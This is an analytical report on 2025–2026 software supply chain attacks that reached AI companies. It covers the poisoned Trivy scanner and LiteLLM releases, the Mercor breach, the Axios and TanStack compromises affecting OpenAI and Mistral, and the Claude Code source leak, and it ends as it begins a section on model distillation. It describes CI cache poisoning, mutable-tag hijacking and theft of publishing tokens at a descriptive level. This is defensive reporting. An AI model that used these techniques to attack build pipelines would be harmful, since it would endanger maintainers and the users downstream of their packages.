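The second worm, like the attacks on Ultralytics and Nx, began with a pipeline mistake that let a stranger's proposed change run with the project's own permissions. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces other attacks to the same mistake and several more to phishing. Credentials that stayed valid for too long made some of these attacks worse.

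Many stolen credentials remained valid after the second worm too. A week after it appeared, more than 60 percent of the npm tokens Wiz had found in the stolen data still worked, and anyone who had copied them could publish more poisoned packages. Microsoft has since found a variant of a later worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, in a campaign that affected more than 400 packages.

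## March and April 2026: A poisoned library exposes a supplier of training data

Four months after the second Shai-Hulud worm, a poisoned package gave attackers a way into Mercor, a data vendor that works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attackers were TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025 and later reached OpenAI and Mistral with more poisoned packages in May. They first targeted a program that companies run to make their software safer.

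### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, searches software for known flaws. Many build pipelines run it automatically, so a poisoned copy could access the pipeline's credentials.

In early March 2026, TeamPCP compromised Trivy's extension for a popular code editor and obtained credentials that let it change the project, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026). Aqua noticed and replaced its secrets but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, traces the start of the campaign to the same risky pipeline setting that let an outsider into Nx.

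On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build pipeline. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers had moved 76 of the add-on's 77 version labels to malicious code. Anyone who controls a repository can change which code a label points to, so pipelines that used one of the moved labels received the attackers' code even though their version setting had not changed. Companies can avoid this by requesting code by its fingerprint, a long number computed from the contents, which changes if the code does.

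One of the pipelines that ran the poisoned scanner belonged to LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI models. Each AI provider expects requests in its own format, and LiteLLM lets developers use one format for all of them. A small project can use it as an ordinary package. A larger company can run it as a gateway, a server that passes on every request its employees and products make to AI models. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that the gateway stores the API keys for every provider the company uses, controls who may use which model, and tracks costs. Someone who breaks into the gateway can therefore get all of those keys at once. Even the package needs at least one key, and it often runs on machines that also hold cloud credentials and database passwords.

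LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief described two faults in their pipeline in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, and all its steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. Trivy only had to check the code for flaws, but it could read those credentials.

On 24 March, TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The code in LiteLLM's public repository did not change, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud keys, database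 passwords, login keys for other machines and environment variables. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made gateway were not affected, because LiteLLM specifies the exact version of each package used to build it.

### Two and a half hours on PyPI

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. It kept starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains. The AI company FutureSearch says one of its engineers was the first to flag the release. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, just over an hour after the first upload. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public warning on GitHub with automated comments and used a maintainer's stolen account to close it as "not planned".

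According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, from the upload until the registry blocked the package. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat that figure, but it is almost certainly too low. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, while all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 a minute. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* estimates about three hours, but PyPI runs the registry and has the best records.

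The number of victims was smaller than the number of downloads because build pipelines download the same packages repeatedly. PyPI estimated from the download rate that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. A project can instead keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every package it uses. PyPI also recommends a cooldown of, for example, three days before installing a new version. Either measure would have kept the March versions out.

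Waiting to install updates can also cause problems. After March, FutureSearch usually stayed a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later installed a version with a fault that disrupted its billing, three weeks after LiteLLM had fixed the fault. Delaying security fixes is more serious, and PyPI advises companies to exempt them from the waiting period.

### The stolen archive

In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of the stolen data. It held 433,909 files, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Hudson Rock traced 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, working from a separate dataset, also found almost 2,500 organisations, but stressed that it was counting exposed credentials, not confirmed break-ins.

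Some of those organisations may never have installed the malicious LiteLLM. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* shows that Cisco's files in the archive came from a machine running the poisoned Trivy. The archive seems to contain data stolen in both attacks.

Many of the files contain working passwords but no company name, email address or server name. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) points out that nobody can warn the owners of those passwords, who will not appear on any list of victims.

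Companies that were warned did not always act. After the August reports, one of the largest American technology companies told security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had changed all its secrets long ago. Beaumont checked and found that almost all of them still worked, Xakep reports.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarises an investigation by Wiz, which found that TeamPCP used a free tool to test which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours of finding a working key, the group began to explore the victim's cloud account. A company that took a week to replace its keys could easily have been too late.

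### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. In March 2026 it was three years old and valued at $10 billion. On 30 March, Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of its data, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. The gang that broke into Nvidia in 2022 used the same name.

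Mercor confirmed a breach the next day. It told reporters that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, that it had moved promptly to contain the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$. Mercor has not publicly confirmed how much data the intruders took or what was in it.

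All the more detailed claims come from the gang. Lapsus$ listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI system. The samples suggest that the gang had real data from Mercor, but they don't prove that it had all four terabytes. Some articles presented the gang's total as confirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Mercor had found about four terabytes exposed, although the breakdown it gave came from court filings and the hackers. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor had not validated the gang's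 figure.

Nobody outside the investigation has shown exactly how the intruders got from LiteLLM into Mercor. Hartman mentions a report that they used a stolen credential for Mercor's VPN, which lets employees reach internal systems from elsewhere. Hudson Rock found Mercor's keys in the stolen archive, including some for Anthropic's models and others for the systems Mercor used to manage projects and move data. It infers that the intruders "likely" used such keys to get in. Both explanations could be true, because intruders can often use one stolen key to get another. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got credentials that TeamPCP had stolen.

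Lapsus$ put the data up for auction and later took down the listing. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* could not establish why, though a sale was one possibility. In a statement that Hudson Rock reproduces, the gang claimed to have sold everything to Chinese companies. Hudson Rock offers no other evidence of a sale, and an extortion gang has good reason to make future victims believe it can find buyers.

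### How a vendor's files reveal a laboratory's methods

If the gang's figures are right, interviews and identity documents made up almost three quarters of the data. Mercor's customers had more reason to worry about much smaller files. According to The Next Web, the breach may have exposed secrets including the criteria for selecting data, the instructions for labelling it and the strategies for training on it.

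Suppose a laboratory orders 3,000 tasks in which a model must find the mistake in a company's accounts. The order describes what makes a good task, which kinds to leave out and what experience the writers need. Each task comes with a grading rule, which might give four points for finding the mistake and two for explaining it, and take away three for accusing an innocent employee of fraud.

A rival who reads that order learns that the laboratory is paying to make its model better at auditing. The penalty suggests that an earlier model was too quick to accuse people. A second order three months later, with twice as many tasks of one kind and none of another, suggests which kind helped. The rival could have learned all this from its own experiments, but it would also have had to pay for the ones that failed.

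A rival could also train its own model on the stolen tasks instead of paying for similar ones, which are expensive. ChinaTalk cites a report that Mercor's annualised revenue had recently reached $1 billion, and argues that specialised data is valuable because it can make models useful in new areas of work.

A vendor knows what a customer ordered, but it would not normally know how the laboratory mixed that data with other material or how much the finished model improved. The vendor's source code may show how its own platform works without showing how OpenAI or Meta trains a model.

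The contractors also see the tasks, so the tasks were never completely secret. But a contractor sees only a few projects and often doesn't know whose model they are for, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. A vendor needs records that connect each project to a customer, at least for billing. When competing laboratories use the same vendor, a thief may be able to compare the laboratories' orders.

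No laboratory has publicly confirmed that the thieves obtained its training data or methods. Such a loss is plausible because Mercor supplies training data, but the published samples don't establish it. A laboratory that found its grading rules among the stolen files would have little reason to announce it, because rivals would then know the files were worth buying.

### Customers, contractors and lawsuits

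Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. WIRED reported the decision in early April, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed it to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April. Meta's pause could keep new material away from Mercor but could not recover anything the thieves had already copied.

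The contractors had less choice, since many had given Mercor identity documents and recorded interviews to get work. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Lawsuits also mention facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Contractors can't change their faces the way they could replace a leaked credit card number, and a thief with a passport scan and a long video of its owner could try to pass identity checks in that person's name.

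Lisa Gill filed a proposed class action against Mercor on 1 April, arguing that the company had failed to protect people's data adequately. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor said that it complies with the law and would "strongly dispute the speculative claims".

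Another suit accuses Mercor of negligence, along with its supplier LiteLLM and the compliance company Delve, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*. It also relies on a 2020 Illinois law that requires employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews and to get their consent. None of the suits is known to have produced a ruling on fault.

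### What a customer can require of a supplier

An earlier breach of a supplier had harmed OpenAI much less because that supplier held much less data. In November 2025 an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to measure how developers used the site where they manage their API accounts. OpenAI said the data included API users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or API keys. A criminal could use those details to write a convincing phishing message, but not to sign in to an account. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

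The simplest requirement is therefore to limit the sensitive information a supplier holds. A laboratory can insist that a data vendor delete finished tasks after delivery, or have the vendor's staff work inside the laboratory's own systems, where it can watch for unusual copying. It can also label projects with codes instead of descriptive names. These measures would not have protected Mercor's contractors, because Mercor collected their documents for its own purposes.

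A customer can also demand particular security measures and ask for evidence of them. After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build pipeline, began replacing permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and started signing its ready-made gateway. It also said it would seek recertification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. LiteLLM might have looked much safer than before to a customer reviewing its suppliers in the summer of 2026.

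By then LiteLLM had already made the mistake that led to its next breach. On 27 May someone there accidentally put the master key to an internal system in a public repository. The team deleted the file about three hours later and noted that it had to cancel the key, but never did. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the internal system, an experimental tool for running AI agents. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then ran jobs in the build pipeline to steal two engineers' tokens and searched other internal systems, mainly for API keys to AI models.

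LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it. That week it had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, started the release with one stolen account and approved it with another. The attacker could also have used the owner's token to switch off the stricter rule, though that might have attracted more attention.

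LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version. This time the ready-made gateway was infected too, and a customer who checked its signature would have found nothing wrong. No known evidence connects the October attacker with TeamPCP.

If a customer had asked LiteLLM whether it had a policy on leaked keys, LiteLLM could truthfully have said yes. To find the forgotten key, the customer would have had to search LiteLLM's old code and test whether the key still worked, which customers rarely have permission to do. Mercor's customers would have had to examine Mercor's suppliers and the scanners those suppliers used, which would have been even harder.

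Customers can protect themselves against a bad release without knowing any of this, by waiting before they install new versions. The October version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the infected gateway images were available for about two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company that waited three days would have avoided both.

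## March to May 2026: Poisoned packages reach OpenAI and Mistral

In the week Mercor confirmed its breach, a different poisoned package affected OpenAI. Axios, which is unrelated to the news site, is a free JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the internet. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. In late March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers and published malicious versions, which CPO Magazine says were available for three hours. These versions installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer remotely.

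CrowdStrike attributes the attack to a North Korean group. Some summaries wrongly credit TeamPCP, which was poisoning Trivy and LiteLLM in the same month.

### OpenAI's signing certificate

On 31 March one of OpenAI's build pipelines downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. The pipeline signed the company's Mac programs, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so it had access to the signing certificate. A thief with that certificate could have made malware look like an OpenAI program.

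OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware "likely" did not get the certificate, mainly because of when the malware ran and when the pipeline loaded the certificate. OpenAI couldn't rule out theft, so it replaced the certificate. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the old certificate, altered OpenAI's software or reached its users' data.

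OpenAI gave customers until 8 May to update, because cancelling the old certificate at once might have stopped them from installing or opening genuine programs. It also arranged for Apple to stop approving new software signed with that certificate. Macs block unapproved programs by default, so a fake ChatGPT app would have worked only if the user had overridden the warning.

Some users hadn't heard about the change. One Mac owner found Codex in the bin and wondered whether Apple and OpenAI were feuding, in a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

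OpenAI blamed two settings in its pipeline. The pipeline requested a tool by a movable label instead of a fixed fingerprint, the same weakness TeamPCP had exploited through Trivy's add-on twelve days earlier. It also had no minimum age for new packages, and a minimum of even one day would have kept out the malicious version of Axios.

### How an attacker published through TanStack

TanStack is a collection of free JavaScript tools for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 TanStack packages, in about six minutes, without stealing anyone's npm password. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, all the maintainers used a second login step, and the project had moved to trusted publishing so that there would be no long-lived publishing token to steal.

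Linsley (2026), in TanStack's *Postmortem*, describes three weaknesses that the attacker combined. None would have been enough without the others.

The attack began with a proposed change to TanStack's code, as the attacks on Ultralytics and Nx had. GitHub can hold back automatic checks on a newcomer's proposal until a maintainer approves them, and it held back TanStack's main checks. But a smaller check, which measured the size of the changed software, used a setting that skips this approval and runs the check with the project's own access. The check had to build the software to measure it, and the build ran the attacker's code.

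TanStack's engineers had seen this danger and split the check into two jobs. The job that ran outsiders' code could only read the repository, and a second job, which ran only trusted code, posted the result. However, the first job also saved downloaded packages in a cache so that later jobs wouldn't have to fetch them again. The read-only restriction did not apply to this cache, which the project's release process also used.

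The attacker's code put altered files in the cache under the label that the release process would later look for. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* counts at least eight uploads of code to the proposal over about 12 hours, which suggests some trial and error. The attacker then edited the proposal until it contained no changes, closed it and deleted the branch, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

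Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from someone else. This started the release process, which loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's program. Under trusted publishing, the release process can request a short-lived token from GitHub that npm accepts. The program took this token from the computer's memory and used it to upload the malicious packages directly to npm. A second unrelated fix restarted the process and led to the second batch.

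The attacker's one mistake was that the program broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and the project's normal publishing step never ran. Linsley thinks that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Instead, an outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases.

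Even then, TanStack could not remove most of the packages, because npm doesn't let authors remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to mark them as unsafe and ask npm to delete them, and people could still install them until npm did.

A researcher had already described the cache trick in 2024. For the theft from memory, the attacker copied code from an attack in March 2025, including the comment crediting its source.

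### Why the signed statements didn't help

Each malicious package came with a valid signed statement of where it was built, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. According to the security company HeroDevs, the check verified a package's origin but not the intent behind it.

CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid statements of this kind. The same thing had already happened to Ultralytics on PyPI in 2024. Nx's malicious packages had no such statement. A company that responded to that attack by rejecting all packages without one would still have installed TanStack's malicious packages.

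The statements can't reveal that someone has tampered with the pipeline itself. A more detailed check might have caught the TanStack attack, since the packages did not come from the publishing step and the release runs had failed. Linsley suggests checking which step published a package. That would make the attack harder, though an attacker who didn't break the tests might be able to insert files into the normal publishing step, as happened at Ultralytics.

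### A worm with a borrowed name

The TanStack packages contained a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which stole credentials and spread much like the Shai-Hulud worms of 2025. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket had been following the campaign since 29 April and suspected that TeamPCP was behind it.

The name has caused some confusion about who was behind the earlier worms, and nobody knows who that was. Eriksen, the researcher who followed the 2025 outbreaks, says in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) that TeamPCP copied the worm but that nothing links the group to the original attacks.

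By 12 May the worm had reached at least 169 packages, according to figures collected in NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026). Of these, 65 belonged to UiPath, which makes software for automating office work. The worm sent stolen data through an encrypted messaging network that other people also use, so there was no attacker-owned server to shut down, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

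### Two devices at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 13 May that the attack had affected two employees' devices. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the intruders got into some of the internal repositories those employees could open and took "limited credential material", but no other information or code. OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and hired an outside firm to investigate. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials or reached customers' data.

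The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its programs for Macs, iPhones and Windows computers. OpenAI does not make clear whether the thieves copied them. It replaced them all, so Mac users had to update again by 12 June. The previous update deadline had passed three days before the attack.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing software that checks where packages come from and a waiting period for new packages. The rollout was in stages, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the infection.

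It makes sense to introduce such a rule gradually, because a mistake in it could stop thousands of engineers from working. But almost six weeks had passed since the Axios attack, and OpenAI could have started with the people whose accounts reached the signing certificates. It could also have kept the certificates out of ordinary repositories. A company can store a signing key in a separate device that signs programs on request and never releases the key. An intruder might still get the device to sign something, but could not take the key and use it later.

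### Mistral's packages

Mistral, a French company that develops open and closed models, also used TanStack. The worm infected a Mistral developer's device and published malicious versions of the company's packages, which customers use to connect their programs to its models. Mistral (2026) lists nine malicious versions of three packages on npm and one version on PyPI.

The first of them appeared on npm less than three and a half hours after the first malicious TanStack package. They stayed there for 188 minutes, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. They were harmless in practice because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version did work, and on Linux machines it collected credentials whenever a program loaded the package. It was available for about three hours.

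Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May and said that the attack had not affected its global infrastructure. Its advisory covers the infected device and the poisoned packages but does not mention stolen code.

### Code for sale

Days after the attack, someone using TeamPCP's name offered Mistral's internal code for sale on a criminal forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports an asking price of $25,000 for about 450 repositories, roughly five gigabytes in total. The seller said they would sell to only one buyer and would publish the files if nobody bought them within a week. Mistral could also pay to have the files deleted, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026).

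The seller said the code covered training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), testing and running models, as well as experiments and future projects. The post listed some of the repositories by name but had no files to download. Several were named after internal versions of Mistral's software for fine-tuning and running models, and one after an evaluation of chatbot security. Other names suggested work for customers, including a 2025 request for proposals from the drug company Pfizer.

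Mistral then confirmed to BleepingComputer that the attackers had got into a system for managing its code, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, which quoted the statement. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, its users' data or its research and testing environments. A spokesperson also told French media that the affected repositories were "non-critical".

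According to Clubic, the spokesperson said that the attackers had sent Mistral an extract from one repository, containing code for managing customers, subscriptions and bills, and for exporting data. The extract is better evidence than a list of names, and it fits Mistral's description, since a company can lose its billing code without revealing how it trains models. But the thieves chose the extract, and it came from only one of a supposed 450 repositories.

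Mistral and the seller may agree about which files the attackers took and disagree only about how important they were. Mistral did not define "core" or "non-critical", and a repository named after fine-tuning could hold anything from a current training method to an abandoned script. Mistral had an obvious reason to play down the loss, as the seller did to exaggerate it. Only someone who could read the files and knew Mistral's work could judge their importance.

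The archive's five gigabytes, divided among 450 repositories, come to about 11 megabytes each, which is normal for source code. The weights of a large model would fill hundreds of times as much space as the whole archive, and the seller did not claim to have any. But the archive is big enough to hold many training methods, since a valuable one may be only a few lines long.

The asking price of $25,000, about $55 a repository, is weak evidence that the code was unimportant. A seller who had recognized an important method in the files would probably have asked for more. But thieves who make their living from stolen passwords may not know what a training method is worth, or may prefer quick money to a long search for a buyer.

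Clubic points out that the repository's name suggests the thieves may have business documents about Pfizer, a well-known customer, though nothing suggests a break-in at Pfizer itself. Mistral said its managed user data was safe, but that would not necessarily cover a sales proposal stored with the company's code.

### What became of the files

On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Police believe the group's campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations.

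Three weeks later, on 17 September, a post headed "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported the next day that Mistral denied a new break-in. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that the new seller, using the name "mrwho", was offering repositories that shared many names with those in the May list.

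The simplest explanation is that someone was reselling the May files. TeamPCP had promised to sell them only once, but it may have shared them among its members, or sold them to a buyer who then resold them to recover some money. Outsiders can't rule out a second theft, because a new intruder would probably find repositories with the same names. They also don't know whether TeamPCP ever found a buyer. Either way, the arrests did not take Mistral's code off the market, and paying $25,000 in May would have bought only a promise from people who may not have had the only copy.

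### Claude Code's source

In March, Anthropic had accidentally published code that attracted much more attention, without being attacked. A packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, according to the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak also revealed some of the company's plans.

When a company releases a program, its build pipeline packages the necessary files and leaves out the rest, such as internal notes and the readable version of the code. One wrong setting can cause the pipeline to publish the extra files too. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer but uses models on Anthropic's servers, so its source code does not contain their weights. The code could still show rivals how Anthropic instructs a model to use tools and what the company planned to build next.

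The useful defence against this kind of leak is a check that compares the files in a package with a list of what should be there and stops the release if it finds anything else. Waiting periods, login checks and short-lived tokens would not have prevented this leak, because authorised people were publishing the product they meant to publish. Unlike Mistral, Anthropic could see exactly what it had given away by opening its own package.

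### Were AI companies the target?

OpenAI wrote in May that attackers were increasingly targeting shared software and development tools "rather than any single company". Most of the evidence supports this, although it is also a convenient view for OpenAI, which had just had its second such incident in two months, because it makes the incident sound like bad luck.

Axios and TanStack are general tools for web programming, and AI companies make up a small share of their users. Mini Shai-Hulud spread automatically to whatever packages its victims could publish. Only four of the 169 packages in the early count were Mistral's, and the npm ones didn't work, so the attackers had evidently not tested them. The name of the file that the PyPI version downloaded might suggest some tailoring. It was the same as that of a popular library for running AI models, perhaps so that the file would look normal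 on an AI developer's machine.

TeamPCP also seems to have cared more about how many victims it reached than who they were. Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* describes the group as a loose network of hackers that ran recruitment contests and rewarded whoever compromised the most widely used packages. Eriksen told Help Net Security that the group was not especially sophisticated but was dangerous because it quickly used techniques others had published.

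TeamPCP hit a lot of AI software, including LiteLLM, Guardrails AI and tools from Lightning AI. This may have been deliberate, as programs that connect to AI models often run on machines that hold valuable keys. It may also reflect how popular such software had become by 2026. TeamPCP got into LiteLLM partly by chance, because LiteLLM used a security scanner that the group had poisoned.

Mistral was probably infected by accident, but someone then chose it as a victim. A worm can steal a developer's credentials without its operators knowing whose they are. To offer Mistral's code for sale, someone had to notice the company's name in the stolen data, use the access to copy hundreds of repositories, pick out the names most likely to impress a buyer and set a price.

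Attackers also targeted well-known companies outside AI. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TeamPCP and Lapsus$ jointly offered GitHub's own repositories for $95,000, nearly four times the price of Mistral's. An extortionist copied the repositories of Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, and demanded money from the company. The attackers may have cared more about whether a company was famous or looked able to pay than whether it worked on AI.

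An AI company therefore gets little protection from being an unlikely target of the original attack. Its engineers use the same packages as everyone else, and criminals who obtain the stolen credentials may try the AI company's first because of its name.

### Waiting before installing

The speed of these attacks is a strong reason to wait before installing new packages. Grafana's build machines ran the malicious TanStack code at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, within about a minute after it was published, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). A researcher warned the public half an hour later, which was very quick by normal standards but much too late for Grafana. A rule against installing packages less than three days old would have protected Grafana, both of OpenAI's affected devices and the developer at Mistral.

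Waiting works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Security companies examine new packages as they appear, so detection doesn't depend entirely on other people getting infected first. But an attacker could write malware that does nothing suspicious for its first two weeks, or disguise a malicious version as an urgent security fix so that companies exempt it from the wait.

Registries can delay new versions for everyone, including people who don't know the setting exists. Computer Crime Research Center reports that TeamPCP's attacks led GitHub and other platforms to introduce short delays before new package versions install automatically. GitHub also plans staged publishing, with a review period for new releases, according to the blog devtake. A review period could have helped TanStack, whose maintainers had not intended to publish anything that evening.

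### Keeping the release process separate

TanStack's experience shows that separating trusted from untrusted work is harder than it looks. A properly isolated release job starts on a clean machine, downloads its packages again and checks their fingerprints, and uses nothing from a job that has handled untrusted code.

After the attack, TanStack first changed the faulty check so that outsiders' code no longer ran with the project's permissions. An hour later it changed the cache's label so that the release process would ignore any files left by the attacker. The next morning it switched off the cache. SafeDep approves of TanStack's decision not to assume that the first fix was complete. Builds are slower without the cache because each job has to download its packages again, but this is a small drawback for a release that may reach millions of computers.

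The same principle applies to OpenAI's Axios incident. A job that needs a signing certificate should not also download new code from the internet. OpenAI could build and test a program in one job, then pass the finished file to a second job that only signs it. The order of steps in the pipeline probably protected the certificate in March, but OpenAI had not planned it as a defence.

### What short-lived tokens can do

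Short-lived tokens expire on their own, so nobody has to remember to cancel them, which Ultralytics failed to do with its old publishing token. But they don't help if an attacker is already inside the pipeline when it requests a token. TanStack's attacker needed the token for only a few seconds. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that developers described trusted publishing as a double-edged sword, because a compromised pipeline can obtain tokens for every package tied to the repository. TanStack could have limited the damage by giving permission to request tokens to a single job that only published packages.

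Linsley also suggests having a person review each release before a token can publish it. This would probably have stopped the May attack, since no maintainer was expecting 84 new versions. Review is less reliable against an intruder who controls the reviewers' accounts. In LiteLLM's second breach, in October 2026, the attacker used a stolen account to approve the malicious release.

### Replacing every stolen credential

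Once malware has stolen credentials, the victim has to cancel them before someone uses them. OpenAI appears to have done this in time. Grafana also replaced credentials on 11 May and believed it had found them all, but it had missed one.

An intruder used that credential on the morning of 14 May and began copying Grafana's repositories that afternoon, almost three days after the infection. The extortion demand came the following evening, but Grafana didn't notice it until the morning of 16 May. Grafana followed the FBI's advice not to pay, and finished replacing or suspending the credentials the intruder might have reached late on 17 May. The intruder had copied all of its repositories, including private ones with internal tools and business contacts, but had not reached customers' production systems. Mandiant later found no evidence of tampering with the code that Grafana delivers to users.

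Grafana had nearly three days in which cancelling one more credential would have prevented the theft. Knowing which credentials the infected machines could reach was a bigger problem than speed. A company that keeps an up-to-date list of these credentials can work through it in an emergency, instead of having to reconstruct it from logs while the thief is testing keys.

Mini Shai-Hulud also made it riskier to replace stolen credentials. SafeDep found a message from the attacker warning that cancelling a stolen GitHub token would wipe its owner's computer, and NewMaxx describes a program in the worm that did this. Removing the infected package did not remove the worm. According to Clubic, it also hid in the settings of Claude Code and a popular code editor, and started again whenever the developer opened them.

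Socket told victims to replace all their credentials immediately, beginning with npm tokens, but Mistral advised its customers to clean the infected systems first. Cleaning first protects the files on the computer but gives the thief more time to use the stolen credentials. That delay can be harmful because TeamPCP is known to start exploring a victim's accounts within a day. A victim could avoid most of this trade-off by shutting down the infected machine and using another one to cancel the credentials.

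Grafana has since set up a service that issues short-lived credentials, each limited to a narrow set of tasks. If a worm runs on one of its build machines again, it should find fewer credentials, and attackers should have less time to use them.

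## 2025 and 2026: Copying a model through its public interface

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the company that made it. Since January 2025, American AI companies have accused a growing number of Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing faulty programs. It collects 50,000 of them and sends each to a stronger model, the teacher, asking it to fix the program and explain every step. The developer runs the fixed programs and discards those that still fail. Then it trains its own model, the student, to produce the teacher's explanation and fix when given the same faulty program. With enough good examples, the student also gets better at fixing programs it has never seen.

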